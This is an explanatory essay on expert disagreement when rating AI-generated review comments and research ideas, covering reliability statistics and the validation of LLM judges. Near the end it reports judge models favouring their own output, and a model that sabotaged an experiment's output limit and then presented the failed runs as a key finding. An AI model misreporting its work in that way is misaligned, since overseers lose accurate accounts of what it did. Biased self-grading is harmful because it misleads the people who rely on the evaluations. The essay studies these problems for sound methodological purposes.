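*CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) studied criticisms in reviews of rejected NeurIPS papers. In a trial, five members of the research team, all doctoral students or full-time researchers in AI, labeled the criticisms in five reviews. They marked what each criticism was about and rated, from 1 to 5, how subjective it was and how far they agreed with it.

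| Question | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Is it about novelty? | 0.776 |
| Is it about related work? | 0.524 |
| Is it about insufficient evidence? | 0.446 |
| Is it about contradictory evidence? | 0.179 |
| Is it about clarity? | 0.000 |
| How subjective is it? | 0.131 or 0.182 |
| Does the rater agree with it? | 0.182 or 0.131 |

The paper swaps the last two figures between its text and its table. Both are low, so the conclusion is the same.

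The raters could usually tell whether a criticism was about novelty but not whether it was justified. One would expect this from competent, attentive raters with different standards. Ou and colleagues call the low agreement figures unsurprising because reviewers also disagree about such things in practice.

But the result for clarity is a reason to be cautious about that explanation. The raters agreed no better than chance on whether a criticism concerned clarity, though the question sounds simple. Ou and colleagues explain that reviewers often write "unclear" when they mean something else. For example, "It is unclear whether the proposed method differs from an earlier one" is about novelty. Comment C would cause the same confusion because it uses "unclear" in a request for evidence. A rule with two or three examples would probably settle most of these cases, so the chance-level agreement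 mainly reflects the instructions.

Unclear instructions may also have lowered the other two figures. A rater could think a criticism is true but too minor to mention, and it isn't obvious from the question whether that counts as agreement. The trial was also so tiny that one or two unusual criticisms could change alpha considerably. Reviews in the full dataset have about three such criticisms on average, so the five in the trial probably contained around 14 in total.

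### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Research ideas are even harder to rate than reviews, because nobody yet knows whether they work. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared researchers' ideas with those from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, on seven topics including bias, coding and factuality.

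The researchers recruited 49 idea writers and 79 reviewers through mailing channels, social media and a conference, and required each person to have at least one paper at a major AI venue. Twenty-four people did both jobs, but none reviewed their own idea. The reviewers had 15 papers on average, and 72 of them had reviewed for major AI venues. A language model rewrote all the ideas in one style, and a researcher checked that the rewriting had preserved the content of the human ideas.

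Reviewers scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10 and wrote a reason for each score. They wrote 298 reviews, two to four for each idea, and spent about half an hour on each review. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

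Si and colleagues measured agreement by splitting each idea's reviewers into two random halves. They used one half's scores to pick the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, then checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. Over 20 random splits, the halves agreed 56.1% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The same measure was 66.0% for NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers on language models at ICLR 2024. On a scale where chance is 0% and perfect agreement is 100%, the three results are 12%, 32% and 44%.

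The researchers preferred this measure to Krippendorff's alpha because each person reviewed only a few ideas, so most reviewer-idea pairs had no score. Alpha can handle missing ratings, though, and every idea had at least two reviews, so they could have reported it as well. The comparison with conferences is also a little unfair, because half of two to four reviewers is only one or two people, whose average is noisier than that of a whole NeurIPS committee.

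Si and colleagues attribute the low agreement to greater subjectivity when reviewers judge ideas without experimental results. That explanation combines two causes. Reviewers may want different things from research, and they also have to judge an idea without knowing whether it works.

Their follow-up supplied that fact. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out a randomly assigned idea, 19 of them human and 24 AI. They spent 103 hours on average and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the papers on a similar form:

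| Average score (1–10) | Human, idea only | Human, carried out | AI, idea only | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between one and two points in each of the four categories, significantly more than the human ideas. After the experiments, the human ideas scored higher in every category, but the differences were not statistically significant with only 43 ideas.

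An idea's score before the experiments barely predicted its score afterwards, which is evidence against the validity of the original scores. Within each group, the correlations ranged from -0.32 to 0.21. They were low partly because the scores were noisy, and two unreliable measurements can't correlate strongly even if they measure the same thing.

Noise may also explain some of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 ideas that researchers carried out had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for the AI ideas in the first study. Some of the 24 had probably received lucky scores, which tend to fall when new people rate the same thing. But this would account for only about a quarter of the fall in effectiveness. The rest suggests the first reviewers shared a mistaken expectation about the AI ideas. Their low agreement did not reveal this mistake, and they could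 still have shared it if they had agreed more.

The reviewers' comments show that, before the experiments were run, they had to guess how well an idea would work. One called an AI idea's success "pretty hard to predict" and scored it on the assumption that the experiments would go well. Once there were results, reviewers commented on small gains, weak comparisons and high computing costs. In six of the AI projects, the researcher had replaced a planned human-rater study with an automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result.

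The later scores are better informed, but they are still opinions, and they partly depend on how well each person carried out the idea. They are also weak evidence about current models, which are far stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some disagreement over research ideas comes from reviewers having to guess how the ideas will turn out. Researchers could measure how much by comparing reviewers' agreement on the same ideas before and after they see results.

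### Teams that agree with themselves

*Common Law Annotations* (Lee, DeLucia and colleagues, 2023) tested whether high agreement is less ambiguous than low agreement by having six pairs of researchers write guidelines for the same task. Each pair rated chatbot replies on five-level scales for appropriateness, information content and humanlikeness. All the pairs started from the same one-sentence definitions and never spoke to the other pairs.

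Two of the pairs rated 50 replies independently, discussed their differences for up to 30 minutes, and rated the same replies again in a new order. They repeated this until their average linear kappa reached 0.7, then moved on to 50 new replies. Agreement fell on the new replies, but both pairs returned to 0.7 after one more discussion. The other four pairs received new replies every round, and none of them reached 0.7.

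Raters in the two successful pairs agreed much more with their own partner than with the other pair, because each pair had invented its own rules. To judge information content, one pair looked at how specific a reply was, while the other counted sentences and checked whether the facts were right. The pairs also disagreed about whether an inappropriate reply could still be humanlike. They agreed fairly well on appropriateness, where both asked whether the reply made sense in context, even though they had never met. The title compares this to common law, in which each country's courts build up their own rules from past cases.

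Lee and colleagues then gave the guidelines to crowd workers who had matched the researchers closely in a trial. The workers' agreement on 400 replies was:

| Workers compared | Appropriateness | Information | Humanlikeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both used the first pair's guideline | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Both used the second pair's guideline | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| One used each guideline | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
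| Same guideline, average of the other four | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Different guidelines among those four | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Workers with the same guideline usually agreed more than workers with different ones, but their agreement was far below the 0.7 that the researchers who wrote the guideline had reached. Much of what the researchers had agreed on was evidently not written down or applied only to the replies they had discussed.

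Similarly, if two teams adopted different rules for Comment C, each could report excellent agreement on actionability among its own raters, even if the two teams gave the comment quite different scores. A reader who saw only the two coefficients would assume that the teams had measured the same thing.

The best check is for a separate team to repeat the study, but this is rarely possible. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, estimate that only 5% of human evaluations in language technology are reported in enough detail to be repeated, and that about 20% could be repeated with the original researchers' help. In the repeats they reviewed, scores usually correlated with the originals, but where the study ranked systems, no repeat reproduced the full ranking.

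### Should researchers reduce disagreement or keep it?

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as error. They ask raters to discuss each disputed item until they agree on one answer, and they count the other answers as mistakes. This makes sense when there is a fact to find. If one rater says that a review comment asks for an experiment the paper already contains and another says it doesn't, one of them is wrong, and keeping both answers as "perspectives" would make no sense. Rating errors also hide real differences between models, so a study with noisy ratings needs more ratings to detect the same improvement.

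Other researchers see disagreement as information. They call it human label variation, because people can have good reasons for giving different answers to the same item. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that such variation can't and shouldn't be eliminated. It cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between answers from language models. More than 30% of the examples had some disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If developers train a model on one agreed answer for each example, it never learns that a large minority wanted something else.

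*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) takes this further by learning how each rater labels and explains items, which can only work if a rater's differences from the others are consistent. Cortes and Lawrence add that, since any committee will make mistakes, they think it fairer for the mistakes to vary, because a mistake that every committee makes will keep out the same kind of paper every time. They also point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references.

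The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they usually have different tasks in mind. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) describes two kinds of rating, prescriptive and descriptive. In prescriptive rating, researchers want everyone to apply the same standard, so disagreement shows that someone has misapplied it or that it is vague. In descriptive rating, they want to know what different people think, so pushing raters toward one answer removes the differences they want to study.

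A single study of review comments can include both prescriptive and descriptive questions. Whether a comment points to a real error is a prescriptive question, and raters should resolve their differences by checking the paper. Whether the comment is worth an author's time is at least partly descriptive. The researchers should classify each question before they see the ratings, because afterwards they may be tempted to call disagreement "perspectives" only because they failed to reduce it.

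Even for a descriptive category, researchers should look for errors. If a rater gives Comment C a 1 after mistaking it for Comment B, the rating doesn't reflect their view of Comment C. It is hard to remove such errors without also removing real differences between raters. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, warns that higher agreement can mean either less arbitrary variation or the loss of meaningful differences. Agreement figures alone don't show which has happened, so the researchers also looked at which kinds of disagreement had shrunk.

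### Is agreement low because the task is subjective?

Many papers explain a low alpha by saying that the task is subjective. This is often plausible, but careless raters and vague instructions can also lower alpha, so the explanation needs evidence.

The most useful evidence, and probably the rarest, comes from repeat ratings. Suppose two raters' helpfulness scores correlate at 0.40. The researchers then ask each rater to score the same comments again a month later. Two possible results would mean very different things:

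| | Raters repeat themselves closely | Raters hardly repeat themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two raters | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correlation between one rater's two sets of scores | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Variation that raters share | 40% | 40% |
| Variation that is personal but stable | 45% | 5% |
| Variation that changes from one occasion to the next | 15% | 55% |

The stable personal share is the second correlation minus the first, and the rest is noise. This assumes that the raters are about equally consistent and don't remember their old scores. In the left column, the raters have firm opinions that differ. In the right column, most of the disagreement is between raters' new scores and their own old ones, so calling the task subjective would be misleading.

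Stable differences alone don't prove that raters have different values. In RevUtil, one rater had a different idea of what a claim is and would probably have applied it just as consistently a month later. Three further kinds of evidence would help rule out such misunderstandings:

- The raters' reasons mention the same facts but give them different weight, and the raters keep their scores after reading each other's reasons.
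- The same raters agree well on factual questions about the same items. Researchers should check for skewed ratings first, because skew can create a false contrast between categories, as it did in the study by Kim and colleagues.
- Agreement stays low after the researchers clarify the instructions and give raters the information they lacked.

With enough ratings, researchers can use a statistical model to look for some of these patterns directly. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the difficulty of items, the strictness of raters, and the tendency of particular raters to accept or reject each other's answers. In its case study, a typical label had about a 90% chance of acceptance, and the remaining disagreement followed stable relationships between raters. The researchers concluded that several consistent interpretations coexisted. A study with three raters and 50 comments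 has too little data for such a model, but it can still collect reasons and repeat ratings.

By these standards, there is fairly good evidence that judging research is partly subjective. Perhaps the most convincing comes from NeurIPS 2021, where co-authors who ranked their joint papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. They had presumably read the papers and knew the experiments, so carelessness and missing information are unlikely explanations, although an author may favor the paper they contributed to most.

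The evidence is weaker for most individual studies. In *CLAIMCHECK*, the raters' level of agreement differed between spotting a criticism about novelty and deciding whether they agreed with a criticism. This suggests that they applied different standards, but the comparison rests on five reviews and a question that the raters may have understood differently. For the research ideas, the reviewers' comments show that they were partly guessing. A study that has collected no evidence about why its raters disagreed should report the disagreement and state that the cause is unknown.

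## How should ratings from experts who disagree be used?

How to use the ratings depends on whether researchers want to judge single items or compare systems. Raters who often disagree about a single review comment can still show that one system writes better comments than another, given enough comments and raters. But averaging ratings does not correct a mistake that all the raters share, and disagreement among human raters also limits how well anyone can test an LLM judge.

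### Turning several ratings into one

Researchers often don't say how they combined ratings. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) examined 284 language-technology conference papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. Only about 30% reported how they handled disagreements. Majority vote was the most common method (38%), followed by averaging (24%) and discussion to a consensus (17%).

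The choice matters, as these invented ratings from three people show:

| Ratings | Mean | Median | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 3 | 3 | none |
| 3, 4, 4 | 3.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1, 5, 5 | 3.7 | 5 | 5 |

The mean uses every rating, so it responds to small improvements. But it hides disagreement, as it did with Comment C. If a strict rater happened to get most of one system's comments, researchers can subtract each rater's average from that rater's ratings before taking the mean, provided that all the raters had a similar mix of comments.

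The median protects against a single odd rating, such as a typing mistake, but with only three raters it discards most of the information. If a comment's ratings improve from 3, 4, 4 to 4, 4, 5, the median stays at 4 while the mean rises by two-thirds of a level.

A majority vote often produces no answer on a five-level scale. In RevUtil, 28% of the comments would get no verifiability score this way. Dropping them would leave mostly comments that are easy to rate.

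Voting also discards what only a minority of raters notice, so it works well only when most raters can find the answer. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 40% chance of noticing that Comment A asks for experiments the appendix already contains. At least two of them will notice only 35% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single rater. If each had an 85% chance, the vote would be right 94% of the time.

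Discussion lets raters share information that others missed, such as a detail in an appendix, but the final score may be a compromise that none of them believes is right. Discussion therefore suits factual questions best.

Keeping the whole distribution of ratings loses no information, but it makes ranking systems awkward, and three ratings are a poor estimate of what the wider community thinks. If 70% of eligible experts would call a comment helpful and 30% would not, three randomly chosen experts will be unanimous 37% of the time.

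The mean rating is usually the sensible choice for comparing systems on a five-level scale, with the individual ratings published alongside it. Having the raters discuss the evidence would be a better way to decide whether a particular criticism is wrong.

### How much averaging helps

Averaging works because the raters' separate errors partly cancel out. The formula given earlier for the intraclass correlation of an average is called the Spearman-Brown formula, after Charles Spearman and William Brown, who published it separately in 1910. If one rating has a reliability of 0.30, the mean of three has a reliability of 3 × 0.30 / (1 + 2 × 0.30) = 0.56, because averaging keeps the 30% of the variance that the raters share and cuts the other 70% to a third of its size.

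The mean of five raters has a reliability of 0.68, and the mean of ten has 0.81. Going from one rater to three adds 0.26, while going from five to ten adds only 0.13. A reliability of 0.90 would take 21 raters, and few studies could recruit that many eligible reviewers for every comment.

The formula assumes that:

- the raters' errors are unrelated to each other
- the raters are equally precise
- they are all rating the same underlying quality
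- the items differ from each other as much as the items used to estimate the reliability of one rating.

Real panels break these assumptions. Raters who talk to each other, or who learned their standards in the same laboratory, make correlated errors. Adding careless raters can even lower the reliability of the mean score. At NeurIPS in 2014, the two committees' average scores agreed less than the formula predicted.

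### Errors that all the raters share

The Spearman-Brown formula treats anything that raters have in common as reliable, including their common mistakes. Suppose that, of the 30% of variance the raters share, 20 percentage points reflect the real quality of the comments and 10 reflect a preference for long comments, unrelated to quality. As the group adds raters, the reliability of the mean rating approaches 1, but the mean rating's correlation with real quality can never exceed 0.82, the square root of 20 / 30.

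Real panels do have shared biases. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to offer support. The ratings used 21 questions from four rating schemes, and the crowd workers' average was higher than the experts' on 18 of them. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not bring them into line with the experts' because most of the workers erred in the same direction.

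That assumes the experts were right. For some conversations, the people who sought support also rated how the reply made them feel. On six of nine questions, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the support seekers and the crowd both inflated their scores out of politeness. This is plausible but hard to prove. Either way, averaging the ratings within each group can't show which group is right.

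### Why two systems can differ clearly when raters don't agree

Suppose System X's comments average 3.4 for helpfulness and System Y's average 3.1. Ratings of each system have a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of one level, and a single rating has a reliability of 0.30. If a rater scored one random comment from each system, X's comment would get the higher score only about 58% of the time, ignoring ties.

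Suppose the group has 200 comments from each system, all on different papers, and one rating for each comment. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(1/200 + 1/200) = 0.10 levels. The observed difference of 0.3 is three times that, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The noise that makes a single rating unreliable has mostly averaged out over 200 comments, although the group still can't say with any confidence which comments are good.

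For a fixed number of ratings, scoring more comments is therefore better for comparing systems, while having more raters per comment is better for judging the comments themselves. With 600 ratings per system, the group could have three raters score each of 200 comments, which gives a standard error of 0.073, or one rater score each of 600 comments, which gives 0.058. Even a study that only compares systems needs a second rating for some comments, to measure agreement.

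This arithmetic fails when the ratings are not independent. Comments on the same paper tend to get similar scores, perhaps because the paper has an obvious flaw that any system would find. Survey statisticians adjust for this by calculating how many independent observations the data are worth:

effective number = number of comments / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *c*)

Here *m* is the number of comments per paper, and *c* is the correlation between scores of comments on the same paper. If the 200 comments from each system cover ten papers and *c* is only 0.10, they carry as much information as about 200 / (1 + 19 × 0.10) = 69 independent comments. The standard error rises from 0.10 to 0.17, so a difference of 0.3 no longer reaches the usual threshold of about two standard errors. Having both systems review the same papers partly solves this problem, because an easy paper then raises both systems' scores.

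Ratings by the same person are linked too. A rater who likes short, blunt comments will favor whichever system writes them, on every paper. If such preferences typically amount to 0.3 levels, using a panel of three raters adds an uncertainty of 0.17 levels to the measured difference between the systems, no matter how many comments the panel scores. This is a serious limitation because small panels are common. Among the papers that gave the number of raters, Mei and colleagues found that three was the most common number, followed by two.

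The simplest precaution is to average the scores within each paper, then compare the systems paper by paper. Researchers can also resample whole papers and whole raters in a bootstrap, or fit a statistical model that includes an effect for each paper and each rater.

### How good could an LLM judge look?

Researchers often test an LLM judge by correlating its scores with the average of a panel. Even a perfect judge would not reach a correlation of 1, because the panel's average contains errors that the judge cannot predict. The highest expected correlation is the square root of the panel's reliability, which is about 0.75 for a panel with a reliability of 0.56.

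With a single-rating reliability of 0.30, the figures are:

| Raters in the panel | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation of a perfect judge | Expected correlation of one more expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.49 |

"Perfect" here means the judge returns exactly the judgement the experts share, including any shared bias. The correlation can exceed the limit by chance in a small sample, or because the judge was trained on the same raters' scores.

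The last column helps in interpreting a judge's correlation with the panel. A correlation of 0.50 with a panel of three sounds mediocre, though it is higher than the roughly 0.41 expected from another expert of the same standard as the panel.

Researchers sometimes correct for the panel's errors by dividing the judge's correlation by the limit, so that 0.60 becomes 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. The corrected figure depends on the estimate of reliability, and would be 0.92 if the true reliability of a single rating were 0.20. Researchers can avoid this correction by leaving out one expert at a time and checking whether the judge or the omitted expert is closer to the average of the others.

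### Comparing judges with people

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, built JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 items that people had rated. They had 11 models rate the same items, mostly with the instructions the people had received. GPT-4o did best overall, with an average kappa of 0.28 on datasets with labels and an average Spearman correlation of 0.50 on those with graded scores. The averages conceal a huge spread:

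| What was rated | One person with the panel | GPT-4o with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Generated recipes (correlation) | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| News summaries in NewsRoom (correlation) | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| English–German translations from 2020 (correlation) | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations in DICES-990 (kappa) | 0.27 | -0.24 |

GPT-4o exceeded the human figure for recipes, although Bavaresco and colleagues call the human figures upper bounds. A single person's ratings are noisy, so a more consistent judge can agree with the panel more closely than its own members do.

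The human figures may also be inflated, because the panel's combined score appears to include the rating of the person it is compared with. If so, three raters whose scores were entirely unrelated would each still correlate at about 0.58 with their own average. The model's ratings are not part of the combined score, so a model that falls slightly short of the human figure may be as good as one of the raters.

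On graded scores, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts, and their agreement with people was higher for human writing than for model-written text. When experts rate a model's review comments, both conditions for lower agreement are present. But the experts and non-experts mostly rated different datasets, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap between the two groups. The models are also old now, so a current one would need a new test on the task at hand.

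The study of supportive conversations seems more encouraging. Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts. Gemini tended to do badly on the questions that divided the experts, which suggests that those questions were unclear.

But 0.58 and 0.60 can't be compared directly. Kumar and colleagues compared each expert with one other expert, but they compared the model with the median of all three, which is less noisy. By the reasoning behind the table of judge correlations, a fourth expert of the same standard should score roughly 0.67 against the three combined. So the model was probably somewhat worse than another expert would have been, though much better than the crowd.

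*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tests whether agreement within a group of experts falls when a model joins it, which avoids having to choose a target. The study used 24 papers on whether a virus similar to one that causes tumors in mice causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and four models answered a long questionnaire about each paper. Overall, GPT-5 and the much cheaper GPT-5 Nano left agreement unchanged, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was consistently more lenient than the experts, for example about how strong a paper's evidence was.

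The method is appealing, but it makes a weak rater hard to detect. Three experts and a model form six pairs, three of which contain only experts. If the experts matched each other 70% of the time and the model matched them 60% of the time, the group's average agreement would fall only to 65%. With 24 papers, a drop that small could easily go unnoticed, so finding no significant change doesn't show that the model is as good as an expert.

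The experts' agreement is also open to interpretation. At least two of the three matched on 92% of the multiple-choice answers, yet alpha was only 0.34. The researchers decided that alpha was too sensitive to single answers and designed their own scores. But the experts may also have agreed less than the 92% suggests, because two of three people often match by luck. With four equally common answers, they would do so 62.5% of the time, and more often if some answers were more common than others.

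The study's overall comparison used one total per paper, which handled the dependence within papers well. Its tests on multiple-choice questions treated all 336 answers as independent observations, although each paper had 14, so those results look more certain than they are.

The models also agreed with each other more than the experts did. A panel of models therefore contains fewer independent opinions than a panel of the same number of experts, and the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the reliability of the models' average rating.

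### Judges that prefer their own work

A judge can correlate highly with a panel and still favor one system. Suppose a judge is perfect except that it adds 0.3 levels to its rating of every comment its own model wrote. If the two systems are equally good, its expected correlation with the panel of three falls only from 0.75 to 0.72, which is easy to miss. But 0.3 levels was the entire difference between System X and System Y. Researchers should therefore compare the judge's average rating with the panel's separately for each system.

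The danger applies to the latest models. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results from grading six models by hand on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models preferred their own output to better human work. Although "better" was the opinion of Epoch's graders, they were applying the standard they use for colleagues, and the work was meant for Epoch.

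More capable models may not solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues in which greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse.

In the hand grading, Claude Fable 5.2 also averaged higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, 82% to 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. But these percentages are easy to misread. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in an earlier round with 11 tasks, a score of 65% meant the work met 65% of the requirements on a checklist, and Epoch would still have rejected or revised it.

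One error can spoil work that meets most of the requirements. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An average over many requirements can hide such an error, just as an average over four categories can hide that a well-written review comment is false. Researchers should report separately how many outputs an expert would accept.

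### What papers leave out

Readers can judge how ratings were combined only if the paper tells them. Mei and colleagues checked their 284 papers for 20 details that would help someone understand or repeat the evaluation. They expected most studies to report 15 or 16 of them. The median was seven, and no paper reported all 20. Some of the results were:

| Detail | Share of papers reporting it |
|---|---|
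| Qualities that people rated | 98% |
| Number of items | 85% |
| Number of raters | 77% |
| Agreement, among papers with more than one rater | 51% |
| Payment | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure rating quality | 22% |
| Standard error, standard deviation or confidence interval | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

These figures overstate how well papers documented their ratings, because a paper received credit for any information at all. Papers that used human ratings to test LLM judges documented those ratings no better, even though errors in them carry over into every later use of the judge.

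A power analysis calculates, before a study begins, how many items the study needs to detect a difference of a given size. In the example with Systems X and Y, a study with one rating per comment would need about 175 independent comments from each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 levels. The median study had 170 items. If these were split evenly between two systems, the difference would have to be about 0.43 levels for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. Many studies may therefore be too small to detect the improvements they test for, and none included a power analysis.

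Mei and colleagues recommend a short paragraph with the essential details and offer one about their own study. Its agreement figures don't match their methods section (73% against 81% on yes-or-no questions), so a second person should probably check the numbers. If the research group in the pruning example extended its evaluation to 60 papers and a second system, its paragraph might read as follows, with invented figures:

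> Two systems each wrote two comments on each of 60 papers about efficient language models, giving 240 comments. We recruited six raters by email and paid them $50 an hour. Each had at least two papers in the main ACL venues or Findings and one more in the ACL Anthology or at a major machine-learning venue (ACL Rolling Review's rule from May 2025). Each had also reviewed at least five papers, and rated only papers they felt qualified to review. None had worked on either system. Raters had the full papers, including appendices, and did not know which system wrote each comment. After a trial on 20 other comments, they scored actionability, grounding and specificity, verifiability, and helpfulness from 1 to 5, using the anchors in our appendix. Three raters scored each comment independently and did not discuss their scores, which we averaged. Ordinal Krippendorff's alpha was 0.58 for actionability,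 0.45 for grounding and specificity, 0.49 for verifiability, and 0.30 for helpfulness. Pairs of raters gave the same score 61%, 54%, 52% and 43% of the time, respectively. The average of three helpfulness scores has an estimated reliability of 0.56. System X averaged 3.4 for helpfulness and System Y 3.1. The 95% interval for the difference, from resampling both papers and raters, is 0.09 to 0.51. We chose the number of comments in advance to give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3. We did not collect reasons or repeat ratings, so we do not know why the raters disagreed. We publish all individual ratings with the paper.
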